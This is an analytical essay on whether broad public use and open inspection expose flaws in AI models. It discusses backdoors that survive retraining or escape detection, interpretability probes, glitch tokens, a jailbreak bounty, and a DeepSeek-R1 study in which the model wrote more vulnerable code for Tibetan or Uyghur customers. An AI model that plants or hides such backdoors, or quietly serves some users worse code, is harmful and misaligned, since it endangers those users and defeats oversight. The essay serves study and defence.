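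A more precise edit, based on the word the method had found, reduced attacks' average success rate to 14% across 17 models. It failed on a few of them and sometimes damaged the model's ordinary answers. Deleting the word from every prompt worked about as well. In a comparison on six triggers, attacks succeeded 5% of the time with this filter and 10% with the edit. But the filter protects only people who install it, and it removes a word somebody may need.

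Goldwasser and colleagues proved that further training can fail altogether. They showed how to rebuild any neural network, at a similar size, so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method no longer changes it. They also proposed running the classifier on several slightly altered copies of an input and averaging the results, a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. This blocks a backdoor triggered by very small changes to the input, but an attacker who knows how much the defender alters the input can use a larger change.

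*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that specialised training has removed some backdoors from language models without knowledge of the trigger. Many users will not attempt a repair, though. Microsoft's scanner does not repair models, and the main option for a flagged model is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.

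Discarding a model is harder if other people have built on it. Developers often fine-tune open-weight models, and a backdoor can survive further training on clean data, so they may pass it on to their own users. Log4j spread through thousands of other projects in much the same way. A project that used Log4j could replace it with a corrected version, but a developer who replaces the original model has to repeat the fine-tuning and test the result again.

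A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. Once it has released the weights, it can only publish a new version and ask people to switch. Conventional software has this problem too, as the slow response to Heartbleed showed, but the owner of a vulnerable server has a reason to install the fix, as does the owner of a backdoored model. If the flaw is that a model will help people carry out an attack, the people who want that help have a reason to keep the old copy. Even if reviewers find such a flaw on the first day, they can't remove it from copies that people have already downloaded.

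The claim about diagnosis therefore holds only partly for models. A crowd with enough examples can often identify what causes the behaviour, but may still not know how to remove it.

### What interpretability research could change

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. If they succeeded well enough, an auditor could read a model more the way a programmer reads source code, and having more readers would start to help.

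In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger made the model switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as text in French.

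Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the backdoor. Other features did control the behaviour, and the researchers could sometimes use them to make a model change language without the trigger. The backdoor therefore had separable parts. Some features recognised the trigger, while others carried the signal forward or kept track of the new language. Anyone repairing the model would need to know which features did what, as Khilar's failed repair shows.

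The Inria researchers knew the trigger from the start, so they were explaining a backdoor they had already found. Simpler tools may need less information. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which almost perfectly recognised when a test model was about to misbehave. The probes worked even when researchers had trained them on general examples that did not include the trigger. A user could run such a probe all the time and block any response it flagged, even if nobody had found the trigger. But the probe might not work on a different kind of model or against an attacker who had trained the model to fool it.

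To support the claim about assurance, interpretability researchers would have to go much further and identify, from the weights alone, every condition under which a model's behaviour changes in an important way, including conditions nobody has thought to test. Good results on models with known backdoors would not be enough, because finding known backdoors, like finding known bugs, does not show how many unknown ones remain.

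Where the proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues apply, better tools also can't detect the backdoors unless somebody solves the mathematical problems behind the proofs. But people who commission a model can make such backdoors harder to plant. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested having several independent parties jointly generate the random numbers for training, so that no single company could choose them, and requiring the company to prove that it had followed the agreed training procedure. This would remove a place to hide a backdoor, much as Arch Linux did when it began building XZ directly from the public repository. However, proving that the procedure was followed would take far more computing than the training itself, and the approach works only if the client already knows exactly how to train the model, which a bank that hires a company for its expertise does not.

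## Public use of AI models as a test, 2022 to 2026

Hardly anyone inspects a model's weights, but hundreds of millions type questions into one every week. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. The company has since argued that releasing models widely helps make later ones safer, because real use exposes risks that laboratory tests miss.

### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment. It explained why it adopted the policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from about March 2025. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every mental task as well as a person, to arrive suddenly. On that view, developers should treat today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to require, as practice for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2,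 an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful models, which would let developers learn how to make each one safe by studying the one before. If progress is gradual, it wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

OpenAI expected that releasing models would show it how people misuse them, give society time to adapt, and let people benefit sooner. Only the first has much to do with finding flaws, so the policy could be sensible even if users are poor at finding them. OpenAI also tests models itself before release, asks outside experts to attack them, and may limit a dangerous future model to trusted users. It cautioned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

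Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the post subtly tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, a lack of known flaws becomes a reason to release. That is reasonable only if people would probably have found any flaws by then, which is the claim about assurance.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. The Information reported on 28 July that the number was close to a billion, and by September OpenAI put it at 1.2 billion. No open-source program discussed so far has had nearly as many people deliberately trying out its features every week.

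### One conversation in a billion

Millions of people used OpenSSL without noticing the Heartbleed flaw, so a large number of users is poor evidence that flaws will be found. Users of an AI model have a better chance of noticing something wrong because they read its answers, but they still have to recognise it as a flaw and tell somebody who can act on it.

Suppose people hold N conversations a week, a share q of them trigger a certain behaviour, and a share r of the people who witness it recognise and report it. The average wait for a report is then

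1/(N × q × r) weeks.

If the behaviour appears once in a billion conversations and there are a billion conversations a week, somebody will see it about once a week. But if only one witness in 10,000 recognises and reports it, the average wait for a report is 10,000 weeks, or about 192 years.

| Witnesses who recognise and report the behaviour | Average wait for a report | Chance of a report within 25 weeks |
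|---|---|---|
| All | 1 week | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 weeks | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 weeks | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 weeks | 0.25% |

Raising the number of conversations from 1 billion to 1.2 billion would cut the longest wait from 192 years to 160. If one witness in 100 reported the behaviour, the longest wait would fall to about two years.

These shares are invented, but there is good reason to expect r to be low. Language models often make ordinary mistakes, so a wrong answer rarely looks like a sign of a deeper fault. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "fortawesome", the name of a project that makes icons for websites. With a space in the middle of the name, a model correctly described a library of icons. Without the space, it described a game about building forts. The model had learned about the project but couldn't interpret the name as typed,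 and a user who got the second answer would probably assume that it had no information about the project.

The company that runs a model can monitor conversations rather than wait for reports, and OpenAI lists such monitoring among its safeguards. OpenSSL's developers never saw the messages that other people's servers sent. Monitoring is an advantage, but someone still has to decide what to search for among billions of conversations, and nobody monitors an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

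The formula is also too pessimistic about some triggers because it treats conversations as independent. A phrase that is very rare overall may be common in one hobby or profession, whose members can tell each other what they notice. The formula is too optimistic about attackers, since someone who already knows the trigger can use it at any time.

### Names that GPT-3 could not repeat

The best-documented oddity of this kind involved the vocabulary of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019 and reused for GPT-3. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. To build the vocabulary, developers usually start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs together most often in a large collection of text. Any string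 that is common enough in that collection gets its own token.

The text used to build a model's vocabulary can differ from the text used to train the model. Several Reddit users had spent years counting upwards together, one post at a time. One of them, davidjl123, had made 163,477 such posts, according to Willison (2023). Their usernames were common enough in the vocabulary text to become tokens, but apparently hardly appeared in the training text. The model therefore never learned to use those tokens, and their embeddings stayed close to their random starting values.

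The researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins came across these tokens in January 2023 while studying something else. They were grouping the embeddings of openly available models by meaning (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*). When they looked for the token nearest to the centre of each group, the same few strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", another Reddit user's name. They found little about the strings online, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave a bewildering answer. When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It answered other strings with insults, or told the researchers that they were a banana.

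The failure had little to do with how strange the strings looked. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that GPT-J, an open model with the same basic vocabulary, could repeat all 100 random English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. They eventually listed 374 of the 50,257 tokens as anomalous and considered 133 of those truly weird.

Anyone could have read the vocabulary during those four years, and a reader would soon have noticed entries such as "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". But such an entry was not obviously a fault until somebody typed it into a model. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces most of the strings to places such as video-game logs and the hidden code of shopping pages, so few people had reason to type them. For most of that time the models also had far fewer users than ChatGPT has now, too few for a fair test of what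 a billion people would find. The case is a better test of open inspection, because Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by examining published embeddings and only then asked ChatGPT about them.

Readers quickly understood the problem once it had been described. They traced the Reddit names and suggested the mismatch between the two collections of text as an explanation. By 14 February, about a month after the discovery, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT to handle the strings normally. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* also credits readers with tracing three Japanese tokens to an ice-cream promotion in a mobile game. This is a very good example of debugging as Raymond describes it, with strangers contributing odd pieces of knowledge that no single team would have had.

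The change to ChatGPT fixed only a small part of the diagnosed problem, and Rumbelow and Watkins could still get strange answers from another OpenAI model. In June 2023, Willison described how GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". *Fishing for Magikarp*, a May 2024 study, introduced automatic ways to find such tokens and estimated that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. Tang and colleagues list GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 among the models that still have glitch tokens.

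Tang and colleagues' own counts are far higher. They called a token a glitch if a model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and found that 17% of the tokens in one version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, were glitches. That figure includes many tokens that the model understands but can't spell, so it is not comparable with the 0.1% to 1% range.

They also showed that the obvious repair can break other tokens. A developer can delete the rule that creates a faulty token, so that the model receives smaller, familiar pieces instead. In Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, deleting the rule for the faulty token "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure", which had worked well. Deleting the rules for all the faulty tokens repaired 41% of them but broke enough normal ones to raise the overall share of failures from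 11.9% to 12.7%. The researchers' own method, which replaces each faulty token individually, repaired 85% on average across ten models.

Glitch tokens are mostly a nuisance, although Tang and colleagues cite work that links them to unsafe answers.

### Code for a customer in Tibet

On 20 November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported a more serious flaw in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. Programmers use such models to write code, and according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

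CrowdStrike's researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one sentence of background, irrelevant to the task, about who the code was for. Without that sentence, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

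The size of the effect is less certain than the headline figure suggests. The researchers tried 121 versions of the background sentence and collected 250 programs for each, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 programs, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons, or three or four out of 120. Chance would be less likely to produce such gaps for several related political subjects, so the general pattern is more convincing than any single percentage. A second language model graded the code and, in a sample of 85, agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether it was vulnerable. The grader's errors would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one, unless the political words also affected its grading.

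An individual user could hardly have discovered this. Someone in Tibet who received a vulnerable program would have had no reason to blame the word "Tibet", since the model also wrote vulnerable programs for everyone else. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between vulnerability rates of 19% and 27.2%, a tester needs roughly 400 programs with the word and 400 without it. A million users might produce that many in a day, but nobody would see the pattern unless someone collected and compared the programs.

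The code could also appear to work. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community group, and the model produced one with a sign-up form, a database and a page for administrators. The site did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see users' private data. A customer who only tried the sign-up form would not have noticed the problem. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe.

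CrowdStrike published its finding about ten months after the model's release, much sooner than most of the software flaws in the earlier studies were found. But its researchers had a good idea of where to look, and they acknowledged that political biases were to some extent easy to anticipate. A less predictable bias might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Because the model's weights were open, the researchers could run it themselves and rule out filters in DeepSeek's own app as the cause of the effect. They could also read the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. The model refused 45% of requests connected with Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the code. CrowdStrike couldn't determine why the code was insecure but thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. It suggested that training meant to make the model follow Chinese political rules had taught it to associate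 certain names with bad things in general.

### Paying people to break a safeguard

Companies can get more from a crowd if they tell people what to look for and reward them for finding it. Anthropic did this with a safeguard described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The safeguard adds filters that check a conversation against written rules about allowed content, and is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. A universal jailbreak is one approach that works on all the forbidden questions in a test.

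In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Anthropic then opened a demonstration with eight questions to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, according to The Decoder. Somebody found a universal jailbreak within the week.

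The first result had been weaker evidence than it sounded. If people like the participants find a universal jailbreak once every 3,000 hours on average, there is a 37% chance that a crowd will find none in 3,000 hours. If they find one every 1,000 hours on average, the chance is still 5%. Finding none therefore ruled out a very weak safeguard, but not one that a new crowd would soon break.

The second crowd may have been larger or more skilled, or the system it attacked may have been easier to break. The prototype had refused many harmless requests, and Anthropic had since produced a version that refused only 0.38% more of them than an unprotected model. Anthropic tested this version mainly with computer-generated attacks before the public round. A small change to a safeguard can weaken it, so the hours people spent attacking the prototype only partly tested its successor.

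Willison criticised the goal of the first round. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. A report that nobody found a universal jailbreak leaves out these partial successes, which matter because an attacker may want the answer to only one of the ten questions.

These challenges are much better tests than ordinary use. The participants were looking for a flaw, could tell when they had found one and had a reason to report it, so r was close to 1. People who break a safeguard in everyday use may keep the method to themselves, because the company will block any method it learns about. But a challenge covers only the kind of flaw its organisers have in mind. Someone trying to win $15,000 for a jailbreak had no reason to check whether a model writes worse code for customers in Tibet.

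### A model's 174 days

Chat models may also disappear before anyone has had time to find their flaws. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled it to leave ChatGPT on 14 October, 174 days later. If flaws in models came to light at the average pace of software vulnerabilities, whose lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve with a mean of 1,501 days, then the share found and fixed in that time would be

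1 − e^(−174/1,501) ≈ 11%.

Public use of AI models can only illustrate the many-eyes claim, because nobody has measured how long flaws in language models last. Far more people use ChatGPT than ever read OpenSSL's code, so flaws with visible effects should surface sooner. Other flaws may surface later, because nobody can read a model's weights as programmers read code.

At this pace, a clean record also provides very little assurance. If a model has a 50% chance of containing a certain flaw, 174 days without anyone finding it lowers that chance only to 47%.

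If the new model has nothing in common with the old one, retiring the old one removes its undiscovered flaws from ChatGPT, but the search has to start again. If five models in a row share the flaw, the search continues for 870 days, and a clean record over that period reduces the probability to 36%. People who rely on an old model's record are therefore assuming that the new one resembles it, but a closer resemblance also makes the new model more likely to have the same flaws.

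Models do inherit flaws from earlier models. GPT-3 got its glitch tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, and Willison thought GPT-4's trouble with " davidjl" probably had the same origin. According to *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's documentation for two open-weight models, their tokenizer extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. In 2025, a programmer found a flaw in GPT-5, whose weights are secret, by searching the open models' embeddings for unusual tokens. GPT-5 could not repeat some of those tokens either.

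A flaw can also pass to a model with a different vocabulary and developer. DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training existing models, including one based on Meta's Llama, on R1's answers, without copying any of R1's weights. CrowdStrike tested the Llama version and found largely the same biases, often more extreme than in R1.

The inheritance of flaws from one model to the next gives some support to iterative deployment, since a developer who finds a flaw in one model can check for it in its successor. OpenAI's argument depends on models resembling each other enough for this to work. But the resemblance helps only with flaws that people have found. When a model is replaced every six months, users remain exposed to the undiscovered flaws its successor inherits, while developers may take the old model's retirement without incident as a good sign.

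### Where a report goes

A person who finds a vulnerability in Bash can report it to the maintainer and expect it to receive a CVE number, but people who find flaws in AI models have had no equally established route. Rumbelow and Watkins described the glitch tokens on a discussion forum, and CrowdStrike published its results on its own website. For the glitch tokens in GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite OpenAI's developer forum.

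*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) argued that outsiders need a better system for reporting AI flaws. It proposed a standard report form, programmes through which developers accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith, and a shared organisation that passes each report to everyone it affects. The shared organisation matters for distilled models, because reporting a flaw in DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek does not alert the people who run a Llama model trained on R1's outputs.

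A standard form would also help with flaws that show up only in statistics over many attempts. A single insecure program is weak evidence of such a flaw, because every model writes some insecure code. A useful report would give the exact model version, the instructions, the number of attempts, and the failure rate with and without the suspicious words, so that the developer could repeat the comparison.

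In 2026, some AI companies offer outsiders bounties for finding flaws, but each company decides which kinds of flaw qualify. Model behaviour also has no equivalent of CVE that most developers use, so a company that builds on somebody else's model may have no simple way to look up the model's known flaws.

Easier reporting could also bring in many mistaken reports. Suppose a new button in a chat program leads one witness in 100, rather than one in 10,000, to report the behaviour that appears once a week. If users also send a mistaken report after one conversation in a million, the company will receive 1,000 of those every week. The first genuine report will arrive after about 100 weeks, and by then the company will have received 100,000 mistaken ones. Grouping similar reports would help the company find common flaws, but it could still easily miss a flaw that only one person has reported.
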